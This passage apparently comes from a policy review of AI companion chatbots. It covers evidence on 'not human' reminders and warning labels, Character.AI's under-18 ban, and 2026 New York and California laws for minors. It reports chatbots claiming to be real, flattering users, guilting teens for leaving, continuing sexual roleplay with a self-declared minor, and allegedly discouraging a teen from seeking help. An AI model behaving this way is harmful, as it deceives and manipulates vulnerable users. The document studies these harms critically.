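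Finally, reminders could hurt users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which users take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is not real. Someone with no one else to talk to may feel even more alone when a reminder that the chatbot is not real interrupts the conversation. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, describes a person whose chatbot claimed to be real. The claim made the user want it to be true, and knowing that it wasn't distressed them.

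At least some users therefore do feel this sadness, but it is unknown whether reminders deepen it. In the Character.AI case, the trouble seems to have started with the chatbot's false claim, which a rule like Washington's would address more directly than a reminder. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could add to suicidal thoughts, citing a young person who expressed a wish to join a chatbot before dying by suicide. This death is a reason for caution, but nothing in their account suggests that a reminder caused the wish.

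### Experiments with warnings in chatbots

No trial seems to have given reminders to people who use a chatbot for comfort and then tracked their loneliness or dependence over months. Two large experiments from 2026 tested similar notices in other kinds of conversation.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no notice. Throughout the conversation, a second group saw a banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human", and a third saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw that warning plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

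The plain notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including trust, how cared for people felt and whether they wanted to use the chatbot again. The stronger warnings lowered trust and the wish to return, but only slightly, by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). They did not make participants feel less understood or cared for, and they did not reliably change how right participants thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

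In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) assigned 1,500 British adults to talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Without a notice, participants moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Participants who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI moved 13.1 points, which was not a meaningful difference. The label did not make people feel less warmly towards the chatbot either.

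The label was easy to see, and almost everyone who got it remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think it failed because participants already knew they had been talking to an AI. In every group, including the one that saw no label, 98–99% knew this. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that goal. Seeing these instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot about 5 points colder.

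Warnings in a chatbot can therefore make a difference if they tell people something they did not know. A companion chatbot might disclose how its company makes money from long conversations, or that the company has instructed it to keep users talking. But weakening an attachment that has grown for a year is very different from changing someone's mind about a tax policy after a few messages, and a disclosure could lose its effect as people see it repeatedly.

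Both experiments also offer lawmakers some reassurance, because if a plain notice had strongly increased people's attachment or their willingness to come back, Ibrahim and colleagues would probably have seen some sign of it. But they did not choose participants for being lonely or attached to a chatbot, and they did not ask whether the notice made anyone sad, so the fear about isolated users remains untested.

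Reminders may seem more promising to outsiders than to the people who will see them. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) showed simulated conversations to 628 Americans and later to 3,646 people in four countries. These observers liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to the warm versions found them more engaging at first. A legislator who reads someone else's chat with a virtual girlfriend may find the illusion weak and assume that a one-sentence reminder will break it.

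### Lessons from gambling and tobacco

Much more research exists on warnings for other products, and some of it is encouraging. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies of messages that interrupt people while they gamble. The messages changed gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But results varied widely between studies, and the evidence covers only the short term.

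The content of a message affects how well it works. Research summarised in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* found that gamblers respond more to questions about their own behaviour, such as whether they know how long they have been playing, than to plain information. Reminders of a person's own limits can also work well. In an experiment described in *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*, 59 students set a spending limit before playing a virtual slot machine. Of those who got a message about the limit, 90% kept to it, compared with 43% of the others.

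A similar kind of reminder has reduced social media use. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports a randomised trial of an app that filled the screen with a reminder after an interval the user had chosen, such as ten minutes on Instagram. The app cut use by about 29 minutes a day.

Gamblers and Instagram users lose track of time and money, so these messages remind them of something they have stopped noticing, and often help them keep a promise to themselves. Someone who confides in a chatbot may well have lost track of the time, but probably hasn't forgotten that it is a chatbot. On this evidence, the break prompt that California requires for minors is more likely to work than the accompanying reminder that the chatbot is not human. The prompt could also come sooner; New Zealand requires gambling machines to interrupt play at least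 every 30 minutes.

Warnings can also provoke reactance, which is resistance to being told what to do. *Beyond Healthiness* explains that people who feel their freedom is threatened want to restore it. They find the forbidden thing more attractive and may think less of the alternatives. A user who sees a notice as an attempt to separate them from their companion might cling to the companion more tightly.

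Reactance to warnings is common. Every label tested in *Impact of health warning labels on snack selection* increased reactance, and labels with pictures increased it more than text-only labels. In *Effectiveness of Mental Health Warnings on Tobacco Packaging*, smokers averaged 8.4 on the reactance scale and non-smokers 6.5. People with mental health problems also scored slightly higher than people without them (7.7 and 7.1). If chatbot users react the same way, notices will most irritate heavy users, whom lawmakers most want to reach.

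However, people can resent a warning and still follow it. The reminder "You are not communicating with a human" also forbids nothing, so it should provoke less resistance than a health warning or an instruction to log off. The blandest version of the reminder is the least likely to annoy people, but it also had no effect in the chatbot experiments.

### When the chatbot breaks off

A chatbot can remind users much more harshly that it is a product with rules by refusing to continue. For example, a user may describe a trauma and the chatbot may respond with sympathy, but then a safety filter detects a risk and replaces the reply with a standard message and a helpline number.

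*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a chatbot's sudden refusal can cause. The harm is secondary because it comes from the safety measure, not the user's original problem. Ni and Yang describe a user of RedNote, a Chinese social media app, who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a warning cut the conversation short. The warning left the user distressed and isolated. They note that ending therapy suddenly, without a transition, counts as abandonment. They worry that people who feel rejected by a chatbot will be less willing to seek help elsewhere.

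This is plausible, and it fits De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, in which people expected to feel grief if a companion turned cold. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) adds that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, the user either escalates or gives up.

But Ni and Yang call their paper a conceptual viewpoint and say that both the harm and their remedy need testing. The reports they cite come from people who were upset enough to write, so they have the same bias as the Replika and #keep4o posts. Nobody has measured how often abrupt refusals cause lasting harm, or compared that harm with what would have happened if the chatbot had kept talking, which in some conversations would have been far more dangerous.

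Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot end the risky part of a conversation gradually. It would explain early on that it has safety rules. If a risk came up, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, say in plain language which limit applied, and make clear that the limit was not the user's fault. It would then offer at least two options, such as drafting a message to someone they trust or planning a call to a helpline.

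Much of this is good manners, and companies could adopt it without waiting for a trial. But parts of it could backfire. The sample dialogue has the chatbot say "Let's take this step together" and invite the user to come back and build on their progress. That may strengthen the attachment of someone who is already dependent. A long, gentle transition could also delay contact with a human when time matters.

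The laws in New York and California both require a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but neither requires the chatbot to end the conversation. It can give the user a crisis line's number and keep talking with them while they decide whether to call.

### The case for keeping reminders

Even if reminders do little to prevent dependence, people have a right to know what they are talking to. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that AI is becoming harder to recognize, especially in voice conversations. It recommends that the model itself say it is an AI whenever a user asks, because companies can remove labels from an app and users can ignore them. Current models vary a lot in how reliably they do this. An honest answer on request also avoids the critics' main worry, since it comes when the person wants to know.

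Chatbot users also include people unlike the adults who take part in online experiments. Young children may not understand what a chatbot is, and some adults lose the ability to tell. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) describes a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York. Even in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 1–2% of participants did not say they had talked to an AI. Some probably clicked the wrong answer, but 1% of a popular chatbot's users can be millions of people.

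A notice could matter a great deal to users like these. But a line of text every three hours is weak protection against a character that insists all evening that it is real, so banning such claims seems at least as important as the reminder.

Reminders cost little to add, which is a good reason to have them, provided nobody relies on them for much. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels can offer "a false sense of protection". Lawmakers who require a notice may feel they have dealt with emotional dependence, and executives whose company displays one may feel entitled to make its chatbot as captivating as they like.

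### Timing and wording

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want researchers to find out when to send them, when to hold them back and how to phrase them. Their main suggestion about timing is that it should depend on the topic of conversation. A reminder during a chat about films is probably harmless, but it could hurt someone who has just written that they have no friends. In Higley's (2026) interview *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo adds that the aim should be to protect vulnerable users without losing the mental health benefits that some people get from chatbots.

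The most promising candidates for wording come from the experiments. Researchers could compare a plain notice with a question about how long the person has been talking, a limit the user set in advance, and a disclosure of what the company wants from the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that general warnings fail partly because people think they apply to someone else, so personal ones are worth trying. They also suggest changing the chatbot's replies, such as by having it ask questions that help users think through a conflict before it takes their side. Others suggest that the prompt direct users to people they know.

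A useful trial would recruit people who already use chatbots for comfort, including some who are lonely, and follow them for months. It should measure distress soon after each reminder, and dependence and loneliness later on. It should also track whether people who dislike the reminders switch to a chatbot that doesn't show them.

New York's law lets companies test different wordings, as long as each one says that the user is not talking to a human. It is less flexible about timing, requiring a reminder at least every three hours. A company could send one early, before a conversation becomes painful. But the law makes no exception for users in distress, so a company that withheld a required reminder for a user's sake would break the law.

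## Character.AI's ban on under-18s

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This is a closer test of prohibition than the Replika and ChatGPT cases, in which adults could still talk to a chatbot in the same app after the changes they protested against. But the ban covered only one company's product, so teenagers could still talk to other chatbots.

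### What the service offered

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021 as a place to create and share characters. A user gives a character a name, a greeting and, optionally, a longer description, and a language model then plays the part for anyone who opens a chat (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026, *Caught in a Mafia Romance*). Replika gives each user one companion, whereas Character.AI's roughly 20 million active users could choose from 18 million characters, including versions of Elon Musk and Dumbledore.

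Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts to find out what people wanted from these characters. The most prominent uses were romantic or intimate roleplay and storytelling in invented worlds. Many of the romantic scenarios gave the character power over the user, for example by making the user its assistant. Companionship was less prominent than the public debate suggests. But a story can easily turn into a relationship, and the researchers saw only what people wrote about their characters, not the conversations themselves.

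Character.AI called itself an entertainment business and set a minimum age of 13, or 16 in Europe. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that more than half of its users belonged to Generation Z or the younger Generation Alpha, and that they spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the site. Many members of Generation Z are adults, so the disclosure doesn't show how many users were under 18. If only one in twenty were, the ban affected a million people.

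### The lawsuits and the ban

In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI for wrongful death. The 14-year-old had died by suicide after forming intimate relationships with chatbots on the app. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company responded the same day with changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations. Blake and colleagues note that Setzer had been playing a character in a fantasy story and that the roleplay extended into deeply personal matters. A rule that allowed storytelling but not confiding would have been hard to apply to such conversations.

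More lawsuits accused the company of endangering children. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, refers to claims that Character.AI's products contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged others to be violent towards their families. These are allegations, and a death that follows heavy use of a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it. Still, the allegations and a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into several companion platforms put the company under great pressure.

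On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would lower this limit over the following weeks. Blake and colleagues put average daily use at 75 minutes, so at first the limit would have affected mainly heavy users. It was a drastic cut for the heaviest, such as a teenager on Reddit who had reported spending 89 hours on the service in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day.

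The ban depended on age assurance, which is any method of estimating or checking a user's age. The company combined its own model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company initially judged age by the type of character a person chose to talk to. This method is bound to misjudge some people, since many adults like cartoon heroes. If these methods left doubt, the company could use facial recognition or ask for an official identity document, according to TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

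Teenagers could still generate images and reread their old chats, and the company promised new ways to make videos, stories and streams with characters. These features might suit teenagers who came to invent stories, but they don't replace a chatbot to confide in.

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* that experts warned against abruptly removing the chatbots from teenagers who relied on them for daily support. The experts worried that these teenagers might experience withdrawal, the distress that can follow suddenly losing something one depends on.

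Character.AI gave 27 days' notice, whereas Luka gave none. Some evidence suggests that notice helps. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they knew in advance that an immersive AI interaction was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached. In their own forum data, expressions of depression trended worse after changes that companies had communicated poorly, although that estimate is uncertain.

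### Teenagers who worried about their use

Namvarpour and colleagues, mostly at Drexel University, provide the most detailed evidence on why teenagers became dependent on Character.AI and why some gave it up. They searched the service's main Reddit forum for posts containing words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit". Software then picked out posts that appeared to come from people aged 13 to 17, and the researchers checked the results by hand. This left 318 posts by 291 people, written between January 2023 and early April 2025. The latest posts came more than seven months before the ban.

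The posts show how teenagers who were already worried about their chatbot use, or had tried to stop, explained it. Because of how the researchers searched, the posts cannot be used to estimate what share of teenage users were dependent.

Emotional reasons for starting to use the chatbots were much more common than creative ones. Thirty-nine posts described coping with stress or distress, 24 mentioned loneliness or isolation, and 13 mentioned support with mental health. Ten described a creative outlet and eight described entertainment. Some teenagers had made characters to stand in for a parent, and one had created a father figure. But these categories add up to only 94 mentions, so at least 224 posts gave none of these reasons.

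The emotional reasons fit the theory of compensatory use. However, 13 posts described use that began casually and later became serious or time-consuming. One teenager used the service only occasionally until becoming depressed, then used it every day. An existing need and an appealing product could both have contributed.

To describe dependence, the researchers used a standard model of behavioural addiction with six components:

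- **Salience:** the activity dominates a person's thoughts and daily life.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to feel better.
- **Tolerance:** they need more of it over time.
- **Withdrawal:** they feel bad without it.
- **Conflict:** it clashes with other parts of life or with their own wishes.
- **Relapse:** they stop and then start again.

Conflict was the most common theme. Sixty posts expressed frustration at being unable to cut down, and 40 described putting Character.AI ahead of everything else. Teenagers wrote about lost sleep, falling grades and skipped classes. Forty-three posts described attachment to particular characters, and 24 described losing relationships or becoming more isolated.

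The evidence of withdrawal is weaker than it looks. The largest group in that category is 22 posts by teenagers upset about updates to the site. Some were grieving for deleted characters, as Replika users did in 2023, but others may simply have been annoyed that the product had got worse. Only five posts described still thinking about the characters after quitting.

Fifteen posts described relapsing after giving up the service. Some teenagers had deleted and reinstalled the app many times, often returning when they felt low. An effective ban could be a relief for them, since it would remove a choice they keep regretting, but it wouldn't help with the low mood that often brought them back.

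### New relationships or tighter filters

The most common reason for wanting to stop, given in 40 posts, was realising that the habit was doing harm. One teenager had spent a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting any closer to a real romance. Another 36 posts asked for advice on quitting. Many of these teenagers therefore already wanted to use the service less, and a company could have helped them do that without banning anyone.

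Two other explanations bear on the argument over prohibition. Eighteen posts credited new relationships or other social activities, such as making friends or starting a job. Several of these teenagers said the urge to use the chatbots faded once they were spending time with people, as critics of prohibition would predict. One saw no reason to keep roleplaying with a chatbot after getting a boyfriend.

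In seventeen posts, users credited tighter filters with getting them to leave. Character.AI had restricted what its characters could say, and some teenagers found the results dull or absurd. One gave up when the filter began blocking hugs. Another, who had once spent more than ten hours a day on the site, lost interest after the company banned violent content. Defenders of restriction can cite these posts as evidence that making a product less appealing gets some people to leave.

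A difference of one post doesn't show which works better. The two groups may overlap, and all the teenagers were explaining their own behaviour, which people often do badly. Someone who has already tired of a chatbot has more time for friends, so a new friendship could result from quitting as well as cause it.

The count may understate the effect of relationships. Filters affected a large share of users, while probably only a minority found a new partner or group of friends in the same period. If equal numbers left for each reason, relationships may have had a stronger effect on those who found them. Teenagers who are happily occupied also have little reason to post on a chatbot forum, while those annoyed by filters have an obvious reason to complain there. Neither point can be tested with 35 posts.

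The teenagers in the 17 posts had stopped using Character.AI, but not necessarily other chatbots. Six posts in the study mentioned trying similar sites, and one teenager who had tried other apps was sad to have left the one they cared about most. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that the filters pushed users away but "did not address the unmet needs that had initially led them there."

That is plausible for a teenager who had nobody else to talk to, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not measure it. Of the 291 post authors, 268 appear in the data only once, so there is usually no later post to show whether a need persisted. Some people who left because the site had become boring may have joined only out of boredom, and the filter could have ended their habit without leaving them with an unmet need.

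Unlike a filter, which makes the product worse until the user chooses to leave, a ban takes it away from people who still love it. The 17 teenagers who chose to leave are therefore a poor guide to how others reacted when they had no choice. Namvarpour and colleagues would prefer chatbots that make it easier for users to leave when they want to, which is one aim of their CARE design framework.

### Teenagers who came for the stories

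Blake and colleagues at the University of Sydney found something very different. They collected data from Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform, between December 2024 and March 2025, also before the ban. They analysed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves, plus 148 posts by under-18s about their characters or changes they wanted to the service.

Half of the members who introduced themselves said they were 13 to 17, and 17% said they were adults. Most of the rest gave no age. Among the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character. A 14-year-old who loved theatre had invented a troupe of unruly travelling actors, and a 13-year-old had made an adventure camp. Others used the chatbots to develop ideas for stories they published on Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction. Several said this had improved their writing or made them more creative.

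Blake and colleagues identify three purposes: restoration (using a character to calm down or feel better), exploration (experimenting with stories) and transformation (working out who one is). The same teenager may do all three at different times. One 14-year-old made characters for roleplay but added, "Other times I came to them to rant and vent." This overlap makes it difficult to ban emotional use without affecting creative use.

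The Sydney and Drexel findings differ partly because the Drexel study searched for posts about addiction, while the Sydney study looked at enthusiasts introducing themselves to fellow fans. In the Sydney sample, 15% of those aged 13 to 17 mentioned a mental health problem and 3% used words related to loneliness. These are probably underestimates, because few people tell strangers they are lonely when introducing themselves. Neither sample represents the typical teenage user, who may never have posted about Character.AI.

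The Sydney study shows that the ban affected many young people who were not using the service mainly to meet emotional needs. The promised videos and stories might have suited some of them. But many wrote their fiction by taking turns with the characters in open-ended chat, so losing the chat meant losing their way of writing.

Even these enthusiasts had doubts about young users. In March 2025, community members held a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised. About 4,000 people answered, and 57% chose 17, the oldest of the reported answers. Half of those who introduced themselves in the community were minors, so some voters probably chose a minimum age above their own.

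### How teenagers reacted to restrictions

For a larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used software to select those that seemed to be by teenagers. The final set contained 3,930 posts about several services, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the software's "teenage" labels were correct, but it missed roughly a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

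Some of the teenagers who discussed age restrictions accepted that younger users needed protection but objected to losing everything. One suggested sensible limits and a block on sexual material. Another argued that many teenagers used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments, so a rule aimed at sexual content should not remove those uses too. One user said that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor.

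The age checks also put some people off. One user, afraid of being hacked or identified, left a platform that asked to verify their face. People who confide in a chatbot because it feels anonymous may be especially reluctant to provide a face scan. The checks could therefore drive away some adults along with the teenagers they are meant to exclude.

The study doesn't count how many people held each of these views, so they could be common or rare. It also reports incidents that are strong reasons for restricting access. One user told a chatbot they were underage, and it continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact in the roleplay. Others described characters that ignored a refusal or turned a parental role into a sexual one. About 800 posts were in a broader category covering characters that imposed romantic, sexual or gendered roles on users.

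These accounts weaken the case for a narrower rule against sexual content alone. A company that could reliably keep such content from minors would have little reason to take away their stories and late-night conversations too. If its filters fail even after a child has stated their age, removing open-ended chat may be the only safeguard that it can provide. Character.AI had already introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors a year before it announced the ban.

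Other harms would remain even if the filters worked perfectly. Some characters acted upset when users said they would be away for a while. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that it wasn't real. Another said that practising romantic conversations with a chatbot had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. A ban would have prevented the first teenager's guilt, but also the practice that helped the second.

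The posts also suggest how some attached users might respond to losing access. One user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another said they could recreate a character on a different service, but it would not feel like the same companion. A third could not bear to wait for access to return and built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool. Determined users can therefore switch, though switching may not restore what they lost.

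### After the cut-off

The ban upset some teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues cite reports of confusion, distress and withdrawal when access ended, and Do and colleagues cite a study that found the loss highly distressing for some users. Neither source shows how many teenagers felt this way or how long it lasted.

Do and colleagues list the ban among 30 changes to AI companions and class it as affecting a vulnerable group, but they report no separate estimate of its effects. Across the 19 changes they analysed, distress was not detectably worse when the affected users were especially vulnerable. This is weak reassurance, because few of the changes targeted such groups and the forums mix teenagers with adults. If a few thousand teenagers were suffering, their posts could easily go unnoticed among everyone else's.

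The ban's reach also depends on how many minors were posing as adults on the service. In the Sydney data, 22 people gave an age under 13, although the service did not allow children that young. They made up only 0.5% of the sample, but others may have hidden their age or left it out. The age checks introduced in November 2025 were stricter than the ones Blake and colleagues had criticised as weak, so the earlier figure is weak evidence of how common false ages were afterwards.

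None of these studies followed the teenagers who lost access, so they do not show how many switched to another chatbot, stayed on Character.AI under a false age, turned to friends or family, or went without. They also do not compare loneliness, sleep or mental health before and after the cut-off. The ban may have helped heavy users who wanted to quit and hurt teenagers who had no other support, and the two effects could cancel out in an average.

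Both sides of the argument therefore have some support, but no evidence from the ban itself shows whether it worked. The earlier filters drove some teenagers away. Others needed the chatbots less once they had people to spend time with, and the ban did nothing to help them find such company. The evidence of harm justifies protecting minors from sexual content and from characters that make them feel guilty about leaving. It is much less clear that teenagers who used a chatbot to write stories, or occasionally after a bad day, were better off without it.

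Character.AI's records could settle part of the question. The company could have counted the accounts it classed as under 18 and how many of them later passed an age check. Surveys of those users could have shown where those who didn't pass went. But less than a year after the ban, the company was bankrupt, as *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported on 24 October. Any figures in the court filings would be useful, though they could not show how the teenagers were doing.

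Their conversations may also be sold in the bankruptcy. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a personal blog post, that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring those records without asking users for permission again.

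## New York's and California's 2026 laws for minors

Character.AI's ban applied only to its own service. In September and October 2026, the governors of California and New York signed laws that apply to every company offering such chatbots to people in their states. Neither law bans minors from using chatbots, but New York's prohibits companies from giving them certain features. California's prohibits similar features and adds time limits, crisis procedures and audits.

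### New York: twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A tool for customer service, research or technical help is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. ChatGPT can respond on almost any topic, so the law covers it. It was debatable whether the state's earlier reminder law did.

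Eight of the twelve features concern feelings and relationships. A chatbot may not suggest to minors that it is human, is alive or has emotions, or deceive them about being a machine. It may not claim a personal or professional relationship with them, present opinions as its own, make emotional appeals or flatter them. It may not ask about their feelings unprompted, or use anything personal they told it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

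The other four features are encouraging suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug use; sexual material; encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help; and overriding a chatbot's safety measures to keep users engaged.

Some of these rules address chatbot behaviour that teenagers had complained about on Reddit. For example, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo mentions chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. But the law also covers any "fictional individual or character" that is human. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from playing the troupe of travelling actors that a 14-year-old had invented on Character.AI.

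Companies must check users' ages before offering any of the twelve features. They may take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult, so people who refuse the check get the child's version. Companies must offer more than one age-check method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data. The January draft would also have let affected users sue, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, but the final law does not.

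### California: limits, procedures and audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and allege that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking their help. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

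Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature bill analysis, he declined to ban the technology for young people and promised a new bill. SB 1119 accordingly lets minors keep using chatbots, but under supervision.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a private bill-tracking site, reproduces the law in full. By default, a company must limit a minor to one hour per session and two hours a day across all its companion chatbots. It must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and that parent can also block a child under 16 from using the chatbot.

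California requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a minor. Several resemble items on New York's list, such as claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest and flattering the child excessively. California's list also includes encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship.

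California's law requires companies to take only reasonable measures to prevent chatbot replies such as "I'm so proud of you" to a teenager, while New York's text contains no similar allowance. The difference matters because a language model can occasionally produce almost anything, so even a careful company's chatbot will sometimes send such a reply.

| | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 |
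|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | Age checks on 1 January 2027, most other duties on 1 July 2027 |
| Time limits | None | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Memory | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions or after 12 hours | Off unless a parent turns it on |
| Crisis help | None in this law | Referral to a crisis service; in imminent danger, an alert to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line |
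| Oversight | Public complaints website | Risk assessments, a published safety policy and independent audits |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

Companies have until 2029 to complete their first audit, and those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption could cover many specialised companion apps, which are designed to form attachments with users. The full audit reports will remain confidential, though companies must publish summaries.

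Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the law defines a companion chatbot by what a product can do, not what it is for, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. They also explain that phones and computers will collect a user's age at set-up and pass an age bracket to each app. On the web, where there may be no such signal, companies will need another way to check age, such as facial analysis or an identity document.

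California's governor declined to ban chatbots for minors, but the state's law gives companies a reason to exclude them. A company that does so only has to check ages and publish a description of how it checks them. It avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. For a company with few teenage customers, exclusion may well be the cheapest way to comply.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it deletes the earlier rules for known minors, including the reminder and break prompt every three hours, but their replacements don't apply until 1 July. Minors in California could have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026, unless companies keep the old safeguards voluntarily or other laws fill the gap.

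### A lonely 15-year-old writing at night

Suppose a 15-year-old with few friends opens a general-purpose chatbot at 11 p.m. Last week she told it her classmates had left her out of a trip, and now it has happened again. Without either law, the chatbot might remember the first trip, say it feels sad for her, call her a wonderful friend and keep talking until 3 a.m.

In New York, the chatbot will not be able to bring up last week's conversation, claim to be sad or offer itself as a friend. It can still explain why groups exclude people and help her work out what to say to a classmate. The law is less clear on whether it can say "I'm so sorry", which is ordinary courtesy but also suggests an emotion. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness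 ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law sets no time limit, so the conversation can still last until three.

In California, the chatbot will also have forgotten the first trip, unless a parent has turned its memory on. It can ask how she feels, but it should not claim to understand her in a special way or encourage her to depend on it. After an hour the session ends. The law doesn't set a minimum break before the next one, so she may be able to start again almost immediately. If she used the same chatbot for an hour of homework that afternoon, she will have only one hour left of her two-hour daily limit. But the limit applies to each company separately, so she can open a competitor's chatbot. If the company counts by calendar day, she gets another two hours at midnight.

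California requires chatbot companies to refer a user to a crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or mentions self-harm. If a company determines that a child is in imminent danger, it must notify a parent with a linked account, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or both. It must also notify a parent, if practicable, when it knows from a child's conversations that the child has seriously self-harmed. Loneliness triggers none of these duties, so if a child tells a chatbot only that she is lonely, her parents will probably never hear about it. New York's new law requires no referral, but it leaves in place the state's 2025 law, under which providers of AI companions must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

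Research gives some support to New York's approach. If teenagers resemble the adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the girl may lose little of lasting value when the chatbot stops claiming to care. But in that trial, personal conversations raised interest in AI companionship even when the chatbot was cold, and New York's law still allows such conversations.

California's limits mainly affect heavy users and would do little about habits that form in a few minutes a day. Still, a limit that helps a 15-year-old get to bed at midnight has some value, even if it doesn't reduce her attachment to the chatbot.

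For a teenager who already has a companion, New York's law could cause the kind of loss Replika users had in 2023. The companion would keep its name and chat history but would no longer express affection or refer to past conversations. Adults who refuse an age check would face the same change. Companies had about nine weeks between the signing and the start date, which is more notice than Luka or Character.AI gave, but the law doesn't require companies to warn users or help them adjust.

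### Proposals in Congress

Some federal bills would go further than either state. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* describes two from autumn 2025. The GUARD Act, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley with members of both parties, would ban AI companions for under-18s. Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act would let minors use them only if a parent or guardian registered the account.

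The bills introduced in 2026 mostly rely on parents and safer design:

- The CHATBOT Act, introduced by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz in April, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.
- The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff in June, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
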